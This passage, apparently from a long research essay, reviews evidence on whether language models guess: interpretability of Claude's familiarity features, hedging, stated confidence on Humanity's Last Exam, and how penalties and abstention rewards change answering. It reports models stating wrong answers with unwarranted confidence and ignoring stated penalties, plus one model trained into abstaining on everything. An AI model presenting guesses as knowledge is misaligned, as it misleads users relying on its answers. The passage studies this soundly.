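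So it is reasonable to say that Claude registers a lack of knowledge when it declines the question about Batkin. But in declining, it abstains rather than guesses. To meet the awareness criterion, a model must register its uncertainty and still give an answer.

Ferrando and colleagues came closest to such a case with another feature, in the chat version of an older Gemma 2B model. They excluded refusals and compared right and wrong answers. Just before the model began its reply, this feature tended to be more active if the answer was going to be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active in sentences about undisclosed or undetermined things, such as one in which the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". This link to the unknown makes it better evidence of registered uncertainty than an arbitrary probe would be. Even so, the feature may predict errors without influencing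 whether the model answers, and it misses many of them.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

The question about Karpathy shows how the familiarity signal can cause a hallucination. Andrej Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher. When asked for one of his papers, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the features that would have led the model to decline to answer. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features, the model declined.

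The mechanism seems to have used familiarity with the person as a proxy for having the fact. This usually works, since a model trained on a lot of text about someone tends to have more facts about them. It fails when the name is common in the training text but the particular fact is rare or absent. Adam Kalai's birthday may be such a case, because his name appears on many research papers and his date of birth probably doesn't. The same mechanism might explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates after being told to answer only if it knew, but this is speculation without an examination of its activations.

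Errors about familiar subjects can also resemble real knowledge in the model's internal states. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on more than 12,000 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model that writes "Chicago" is wrong, but it is relying on a strong association between Obama and that city. If it writes that an unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, her name has contributed little to the answer.

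To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. For Llama, 16% of the errors were associated. The share depended heavily on how well known the subject was, which they judged by its Wikipedia page views:

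| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed | 5% | 1% | 94% | about 1% |
| Most viewed | 52% | 14% | 34% | about 29% |

Existing detection methods separated Llama's unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.69, and the lower end is no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. They acknowledge that part of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers comes from how they defined the groups, but other interventions not used in the definition showed the same pattern.

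The researchers then tried to train the model to decline while keeping its correct answers. It learned to decline on 82% of the unassociated errors but only 33% of the associated ones. So the model can learn to act on the same information that lets researchers tell an unfamiliar Brenda Johnston from a familiar Obama, though this doesn't show that it used that information before the training. A sentence that breaks off at "was born in the city of" is also much more naturally completed with a city than with "I don't know", so the answer "Portland" is weak evidence that the model disregarded its own doubt.

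There is less evidence that associated errors meet the awareness criterion. Cheang and colleagues found little in the activations to distinguish these errors from recalled facts, so the model may have had no internal sign of doubt to disregard. The Karpathy answer is similar, although the "known answer" features were less active than they were for a fact the model knew. They still suppressed the "can't answer" features. If the model had registered that it didn't know and answered anyway, the "can't answer" features should have stayed active while it named a paper.

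The title it gave could still be a guess by the spread criterion, because once the model is going to answer, its probability may be divided among several famous papers. But the step that let it answer looks more like mistaken recognition than a decision to risk an answer despite doubts. A man who waves to a stranger because he thinks she is an old colleague makes a similar mistake.

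## Does the model say when it is unsure?

People often mark their guesses with words such as "I think" or "probably", and a language model can write the same words. If a model hedged mainly when it lacked the answer, its wording would be good evidence that it meets the awareness criterion, because something in the model would have to track whether it had the answer. A lack of hedges is weaker evidence that it fails the criterion. The student who wrote 1746, for example, knew she was guessing but didn't indicate it on her exam paper.

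Researchers can count the hedges a model writes without being asked, or they can ask it how confident it is, usually as a percentage. Chatbot users normally see only the hedges. Asking for a percentage also gives the model a new task, and it may produce a sensible number even if nothing like that number affected its original answer.

### Hedges that nobody asked for

Sadi and colleagues, who removed the subjects from factual questions, also asked every question in full and looked for hedges in the answers. Their five models were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Of the 142 questions, 78 were about trivia and geography. The other 64, which they called specialist questions, came from tests of medical and legal knowledge and from TruthfulQA. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and turned written reasoning off or down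 to its lowest setting.

They registered four hypotheses before scoring any answers:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The error rate is at least 15 points higher on specialist questions without a subject than on complete general questions | 67.2% against 28.9% |
| A model that is wrong still sounds sure of itself | 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge |
| Every model does at least 10 points worse on specialist questions | gaps of 21.0 to 25.1 points |
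| Behaviour depends on identity: stereotyped pronouns for occupations, different answers for lay and expert users, fewer safety warnings for experts | stereotyped pronouns, but equally long answers for patients and physicians, and no fewer warnings for experts |

Two of the researchers sorted the answers into three classes by their wording. "Hedged" answers contained phrases such as "I think" or "might", and "assertive" ones contained words such as "definitely". The class between them, "qualified", included both plain statements and answers with "likely" or "generally". Since "likely" and "generally" were not counted as hedging, the 75.3% somewhat overstates how often an error came with no sign of doubt. The instruction to be concise may also have discouraged hedging.

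The paper's percentages imply the following counts for the complete and incomplete questions together:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

A hedge is a useful warning when it appears, but most wrong answers don't have one. Sadi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.56 for using hedges to detect wrong answers, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The score is low largely because a randomly chosen wrong answer and a randomly chosen right one are worded with equal certainty about 70% of the time, usually with no hedge in either.

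These figures don't show how many of the 390 unhedged errors were guesses. Some, especially on TruthfulQA, may be misconceptions to which the model gave nearly all its probability. In those cases, an unhedged answer would match the probability the model gave it.

The incomplete questions are a better test, because a model that answers "Of which tribe was this chief?" has to assume which chief is meant. The models named the subject they had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of 471 answers. Among wrong answers, 27.3% contained a hedge when the question was incomplete and 22.3% when it was complete, a difference that could be due to chance.

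The models' wording changes when a question is missing information, but too little for a user to rely on it. Sadi and colleagues' conclusion that the wording of a guess does not reveal that it is one is therefore slightly too strong. Right answers contained hedges 16.4% of the time when the question was incomplete, against 8.2% when it was complete. For right and wrong answers together, the rates were about 22% and about 14%. The models also asked for clarification or declined to answer on a third of the incomplete questions, which lets the user know that something is missing.

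### Confidence on request

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on which researchers routinely ask models for their confidence. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*. Each model gives an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The calibration error is a variant of ECE that squares the gap in each bin, so that large gaps count for more:

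RMS error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − conf_b)² )

The first four rows below come from the *Nature* paper. The rest come from Scale's May 2026 leaderboard, as listed in Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | Right answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
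| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |

By November 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* was right on 54.8% of the questions and had a calibration error of 39. The second most accurate model was right on 46.5% and had a calibration error of 20, the lowest on the list.

The older models' very high errors are partly due to how the exam was made, because contributors' questions went forward only if leading models of the time failed them. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets some answers wrong at 95% confidence, and on an exam of only those questions it would be 95% confident and get none right. The selection matters less for later models, which weren't used to screen the questions, although they may share some of the older models' mistakes.

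The improvement since then is also hard to interpret, because a model's error can fall even if its confidence remains unrelated to which answers are right. For example, a model that stated 94% confidence in every answer would have an error of 91 if it were right 3% of the time and 39 if it were right 55% of the time.

*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its calibration error on the exam was 34, far below the 83 of its predecessor o1. But when the researchers replaced o3's stated confidence with random numbers from 0 to 100, the error rose only to 36. The model's stated confidence was spread almost evenly over the whole range, with no clear relation to accuracy.

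Still, o3 was more confident on the easier of the two sets. It stated 55% on average on the exam and 84% on GSM8K, a much easier set of school mathematics problems, where it was right 97% of the time. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence, its average on GSM8K rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9. Yet it gave no explanation, and its accuracy didn't change. If a small change in the request can shift the stated confidence this much, that confidence is not a simple readout of an internal state.

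A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also overconfident in some tests. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked for its confidence in 123 answers in a test where the relevant evidence was buried. The model gave 118 of the answers a confidence of at least 90%, with an average of 98%, but 81% of those 118 were right. By these figures, 22 of its 26 wrong answers had at least 90% confidence. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence ratings and was better calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was overconfident when predicting which of 87 open mathematical conjectures it could resolve. It gave itself a 62% chance on average and succeeded on 10%.

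Results are better on other tests. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models, compared with 0.48 for models without reasoning training. A high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence, since a model whose stated confidence was always 20 points above its accuracy would have a correlation of 1. On proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and larger errors for the other models it tested.

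*ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes questions whose answers the models shouldn't be able to know. Its confidence scale starts at 25%, which stands for "I don't know". Strong models tended to give 25% on these questions, although they were right far more than a quarter of the time. The number seems to have been a label for not knowing rather than an estimate of their chances, which is about as close as a model comes to marking an answer as a guess.

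Such answers are good evidence that a model can detect gaps in its knowledge when the task asks it to, but weaker evidence that it does so when giving ordinary answers. In Han and colleagues' format, the model writes an explanation, then the answer and then its confidence, so it can judge an answer it has already written. The uncertainty it reports may have been present while it was writing the answer, or may have arisen only when it was asked for its confidence.

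### Doubts in the written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before the final answer, and they can express doubt there. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorted sentences from such reasoning into types and found one that expresses uncertainty, as in "I think it's the latter, but I'm not entirely sure." A model that writes this and then states its answer without qualification appears to be guessing, but the final answer doesn't show it.

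*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that, on questions with no proper answer, models expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave definitive final responses. Models trained to reason were also worse at abstaining than the versions they came from. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

When a model expresses doubt and then answers without it, the answer isn't always a hidden guess. If the model writes "I'm not sure", checks its calculation and finds it correct, it has good reason to drop the doubt. But if the question is unanswerable, checking can't supply the missing information, so the answer should still express the doubt.

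A model generates its answer from input that includes its reasoning, so doubt written there can influence the answer, though it does not necessarily do so. The reasoning also carries some information about errors. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measured how a model's uncertainty changes as it reasons, and these changes predicted whether its answers to mathematical and logical problems were right. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) derives an uncertainty score from the balance between hedging words and checking words in the reasoning. It uses a separate word list for each model because models express doubt in different ways.

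*Tracing Uncertainty* points out that reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers, not valid reasoning. "I'm not entirely sure" may therefore reflect a state that tracks missing knowledge, or it may just be a common phrase at that point in this kind of text. A direct test would be to delete the sentence, let the model continue and see whether it answers differently or abstains less. In *AbstentionBench*, more written doubt did not lead to more abstention, which is some reason for caution. The sentence is better evidence that the model registered uncertainty than an answer without it would be, but it is not a record of how the model reached its answer.

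More reasoning can help a model express its uncertainty more accurately. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), GPT-5's hedges and stated confidence percentages both matched its accuracy better when it wrote about 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question than when it wrote none.

Written reasoning can make the probability of a model's answer less useful for detecting errors. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. As their reasoning approached a conclusion, the probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared versions of one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with and without written reasoning. Without reasoning, the entropy of the answer detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.899. With reasoning, the AUROC was 0.492, no better than chance.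 The entropy of the reasoning itself had an AUROC of 0.647.

To find out whether an answer was a guess under the spread criterion, one has to sample the model's reasoning and answer together, just as one has to sample the first "Yes" or "No" along with the explanation that follows it. Suppose a model reasons that a building is "probably in Italy, though it could be Greece" and then answers "Italy". Given that reasoning, "Italy" may have a probability of 99%, but if the model started again from the question, its reasoning might lead to Greece.

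### Is an unmarked guess still a guess?

The spread criterion doesn't depend on wording, so a date stated without a hedge can meet it. The awareness criterion requires only that the model register its uncertainty, not that it express it. An answer without a hedge can therefore still be a guess, and leaving out the hedge is a fault in how the model presents it.

Readers tend to take plain statements as more reliable than they are, though a plain statement arguably doesn't claim any particular level of confidence. "15-06" is the shortest way to give a date, and Sadi and colleagues put plain statements in their middle category rather than with the assertive ones.

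Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this with 301 participants and three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The participants saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. For comparison, the researchers took the model's own confidence from its token probabilities, using P(True) for the short-answer questions. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones when the models explained themselves in their usual way:

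| Model and questions | Model's probabilities | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Most knew little about the subjects, so they had to judge largely by the explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors.

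In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their actual confidence, and participants adjusted their estimates accordingly. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's probabilities, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. So the models' probabilities contained information that people could have used but that the usual wording didn't convey. The matching phrases didn't help participants choose better answers themselves, probably because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted.

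So a guess stated without hedging can look like knowledge even when the model isn't hiding anything. To bluff as the student did, the model would have to register doubt and leave it out of its answer. The closest case is a model that states a doubt in its reasoning but omits it from its answer. When Claude named the wrong paper by Karpathy, there may have been little doubt to express.

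## Does the model guess more when guessing pays?

The student who wrote 1746 was guessing by the stakes criterion, since she would have left a blank if errors were penalized. Researchers can test a language model the same way by asking it the same questions under different scoring rules and checking whether it abstains more often as the penalty for errors increases.

Scoring can also affect a model earlier, while developers are training it and deciding which version to release. Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on this influence.

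### Why accuracy scores never reward "I don't know"

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Abstaining earns zero points, the same as a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the test-taker believes about a question, provided that some answer would count as correct. For example, a model that picked random dates for 1,000 unknown birthdays would get about three right and 997 wrong, but its accuracy would still be higher than that of a model that always said "I don't know".

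A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). This value is the correctness threshold, t. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 75% corresponds to a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3.

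| Penalty for an error | Correctness threshold | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

An examiner can set the same threshold without penalties by giving t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. If an abstention gets 75% of the credit, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

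Few benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models, deduct points for wrong answers or give credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten that feature on influential leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives any credit for uncertainty. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" might still earn only 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair reply containing hallucinations might earn 5 or 6. One exception is the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each error, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

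Developers usually use benchmark scores to compare trained models rather than as a training signal. The scores then influence which data, methods and versions they keep. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that abstains when unsure and a similar Model B that always guesses. Model B gets the higher accuracy, so developers who select for accuracy will prefer it.

Two OpenAI models come close to this pair. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was right on 20.6% of the questions and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, although it made nearly four times as many errors. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, so a lower score on one benchmark evidently didn't stop it from releasing a model that abstains more. The argument identifies a pressure on developers, but how strong that pressure is compared with their other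 aims remains an open question.

### Four leading models with and without penalties

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning a scoring rule. They report each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1, calculated as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 37% of the questions and scored 7%, so it was wrong on about 30% and abstained on the remaining 33%.

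| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 21% | 63% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 77% | 3% | 20% |

For the last column, the researchers told the models that errors carried no penalty and that they should never abstain. The share of questions Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly rose from 37% to 46%. If it answered every question and changed none of its earlier answers, about 27% of the answers that replaced its abstentions were right. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, but only about 9% of its additional answers were right. Under these instructions, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini.

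These additional answers can reasonably be called guesses, since the models gave them when told to guess and otherwise mostly abstained. They are weaker evidence that the models respond to stakes, because the prompt ruled out abstaining. A model could produce them just by following that instruction, regardless of the penalty for a wrong answer.

The researchers then stated thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, which are equivalent to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. All four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. At 50%, their scores also improved on those from the first round, when the prompt had said nothing about scoring:

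| Model | Score at a penalty of 1, rule not stated | Score at a penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it abstained more often. Replacing a random half of its answers with abstentions would have lowered the score to about 0.01, so the rise suggests that the model withheld many more wrong answers than right ones. To do that, it must have had some usable information about which answers were doubtful. This is better evidence for the awareness criterion than most stated confidence, because the information affected what the model did.

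At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The models answered less often as the penalty rose, but they still answered too often.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. With no scoring rule stated, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%. The check therefore lowers accuracy but looks very useful on a score that penalizes errors. It removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, as one would expect if many of them came from a wide spread of possible answers. It removed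 only about a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5, which had already abstained on many questions.

### Penalties that make little difference

Other researchers have found almost no response to penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science and school mathematics. At a penalty of 100, an answer is worth giving only if it has a better than 99% chance of being right, but the models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, continued to answer almost every question.

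The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty either, and it was often far below the threshold for answering. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% at penalties of 10 and above, where the threshold is at least 91%. Wang and colleagues then released an answer only if its stated confidence reached the threshold, instead of letting the models decide. This raised GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. Its stated confidence therefore contained information that it had largely not used when deciding whether to answer. Telling the models to use their confidence in these decisions made almost no difference.

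Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the same with 11 leading models and penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions about school mathematics, medicine and science, and got more than 10% wrong.

The wording of the instructions may partly explain why the models in the *Nature* experiment responded when these did not. Kalai and colleagues told the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below, say, 75%. Mohamadi and colleagues stated the penalty and asked the models to maximize their expected score, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. The questions also differed. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, and GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of them even with no penalty. The same model answered nearly everything in Wang and colleagues' tests. It may have learned to abstain on questions about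 obscure names and dates but not on difficult reasoning problems, regardless of the penalty for errors.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the wording from that of the threshold. He gave 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) short factual questions with Kalai and colleagues' scoring instructions. In half the conditions, he also told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

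| Stated threshold | Abstained, original wording | Abstained, with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The extra line greatly changed how often the models abstained, while the threshold barely affected it. With the original wording, the models abstained slightly less at 90% than at 50%. A near-constant abstention rate can be rational, since a model that gave every answer less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain at all three thresholds. But with the original wording, the models declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5% of the questions. A model that compared a fixed estimate of its chances with the threshold would never do that.

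Moon also showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, but when it wasn't given the probability, its abstention rate rose by only 3.4 percentage points between the 50% and 90% thresholds. Evidently, a model that can apply a rule to a number in the prompt won't necessarily apply it to its own uncertainty.

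These are small models, and on SimpleQA none of the four finished ones abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%, unlike the four leading models. Moon's results therefore don't refute the *Nature* experiment, but they show that a high abstention rate under a stated penalty can come from the mention of abstaining. So the best evidence that a model responds to stakes is a change in abstention when only the number changes.

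*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* takes a more direct approach. This 2026 study gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an added option to abstain. It modelled the second decision as

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

where the β's are weights fitted to the model's decisions. From these the researchers calculated the confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain, which is the threshold implied by its behaviour. According to Moon's summary, confidence predicted abstention, and in one model the researchers found evidence that it caused abstention. Large models abstained more when told to use a higher threshold but didn't follow it closely. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when told that a 10% chance of being right was enough.

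### What happens when training rewards abstention

The incentive account makes a clearer prediction about training. If rewarding only correct answers trains models to answer every question, then rewarding abstention more than an error should lead them to abstain on some questions. This reward is part of the training signal, whereas benchmark scores affect training only through developers' choices.

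*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward using the same starting models and training method. One reward gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the second reward sets the threshold at 50%.

The training method samples several responses to a question, compares each one's reward with the group's average, and makes those above the average more likely. Suppose a model doesn't know an answer and its eight responses are four errors and four abstentions. Under the first reward, all eight get −1, so training favours none of them. If one response is right by chance, it alone scores above the average, and training makes abstention less likely. Under the second reward, the four errors and four abstentions average −0.5.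 The abstentions score above that and the errors below, so the model learns to abstain more.

The results followed this logic. Llama 3.1 8B answered factual questions from a benchmark called CRAG without access to documents. The first reward reduced abstention from about 15% to zero and raised the share of wrong answers from 44.5% to 57.2%. The second raised abstention to 45% and cut wrong answers to 16.3%. The share of right answers differed much less, at 42.8% under the first reward and 38.7% under the second. If the two trained models differed only in when they abstained, the extra abstention under the second reward removed about one right answer for every ten wrong ones.

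Other researchers varied how much an error cost. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate versions of a model with different penalties on mathematics problems. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, fixed the penalty at 1 and varied the reward r for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. Answering then pays only if p is above (1 + r)/2. The table converts each reward into the threshold it implies:

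| Model and study | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wei and colleagues | 0% | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| | 50% | 39% | 16% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Mohamadi and colleagues | 0% | 89% | 11% | about 0% |
| | 50% | 88% | 6% | about 6% |
| | 91% | 63% | 3% | 34% |
| Qwen3 4B, Jha and colleagues | 25% | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| | 50% | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| | 65% | 48% | 10% | 41% |
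| Granite 3.3 2B, Jha and colleagues | 25% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In every case, a higher threshold led to fewer errors and more abstentions, although Jha and colleagues tested only about 100 questions, so their percentages are rough. Granite's complete refusal to answer makes some sense because abstaining earned 0.3 per question, while answering everything would have averaged slightly below zero. A model that could tell its good answers from its bad ones would have scored higher still, and Granite had shown some ability to do this at the 50% threshold.

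Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a reward that allows guessing but penalizes a model for overstating its confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is p, the model does best by stating q = p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving its likeliest answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence and −0.80 if it states 100%.

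Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. With a reward for right answers alone, the model got 63.0% right and had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. With the new reward, it got 62.1% right and had a calibration error of 0.03. On six other datasets, the new reward reduced calibration error by less, from 0.46 to 0.21.

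After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.50. The token probabilities of the same answers had an AUROC of 0.72, so the model still had information about its likely errors. Ordinary training had not rewarded it for stating that information.

These experiments support the claim that rewarding only right answers can produce a model that answers when it should abstain. They don't show that such rewards cause most hallucinations in commercial chatbots, because companies combine several kinds of training and rarely publish the details. Base models also make up answers before they're trained with such rewards, for the statistical reasons Kalai and colleagues describe.

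False answers can also increase without any change in incentives. According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on new information can lower its hallucination rate at first and raise it later. Such fine-tuning normally uses the same loss throughout, so a growing reward for guessing can't explain the reversal. Damage to stored facts, which Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues later described, could explain it under any scoring rule.

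### Strategy or trained habit?

A model trained with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers abstains more than one trained with no penalty, but this doesn't show that either model adjusts its guessing to the stakes. Each could have learned a fixed habit that suited its own reward. To test whether a model adjusts, researchers have to change the penalty in the prompt and keep the model the same.

Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model to abstain more when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher. For each training problem, they drew a penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated it in the prompt. The model abstained only slightly more as the stated penalty rose, and it didn't perform as well as the models they had trained separately for each penalty.

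Terven and colleagues had similar difficulty with Qwen3-14B. They trained it with stated thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested it at 65% and 85%. The share of TriviaQA questions it answered was only 2.0 percentage points lower at 85% than at 65%. In a control, the prompts stated the same thresholds but the reward always used a threshold of 75%, and the share fell by 2.2 points. The small drop therefore can't be credited to varying the reward with the stated threshold.

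They point out a reason this lesson is hard to learn. If all the responses a model samples to a question are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount. The differences between the rewards stay the same, so the model learns nothing from the reduction. It can learn from the reduction only when a group contains both answers and abstentions.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model sometimes produces, so a model that almost always answers can fail to learn to abstain. Jha and colleagues' Granite model abstained on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems before reinforcement learning and on none afterwards, even though the reward made abstaining better than an error. When the researchers first trained the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", and then used a lower reward for abstaining during reinforcement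 learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems.

Moon's training experiments show that a learned habit of abstaining can be narrow. He trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, using estimates of its chance of being right on each question. On new questions, the model answered 31% at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. Another version, trained on four thresholds and more examples, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, a threshold not included in its training. So training can bring a model closer to a general rule, at least when it covers enough cases.

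But a small change in the prompt removed the caution in both versions. At the 75% threshold, the first version answered 1% of the questions. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%, and the same sentence brought the second version back up to 93%. The added sentence doesn't change the penalty for an error or the chance of being right. A student who left a question blank because of the penalty would have no reason to answer it after being told to keep answers short.

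The four leading models in the *Nature* experiment did better than this, since the answers they withdrew as the penalty for errors rose were mostly wrong. By the stakes criterion, the withdrawn answers had been guesses. The many wrong answers the models still gave at a penalty of 9 don't count as guesses on this evidence, even where the model's probability was widely spread, because the penalty didn't stop the model from giving them.

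## How does this compare with the way people guess?

The student who wrote 1746 had several possible years in mind, noticed that she was unsure, and considered what would happen if she was wrong. She is an invented ideal, and real people often don't do all three. If we still call their answers guesses, we can't fairly hold a language model to a stricter standard.

### Do people draw their answers from a spread?

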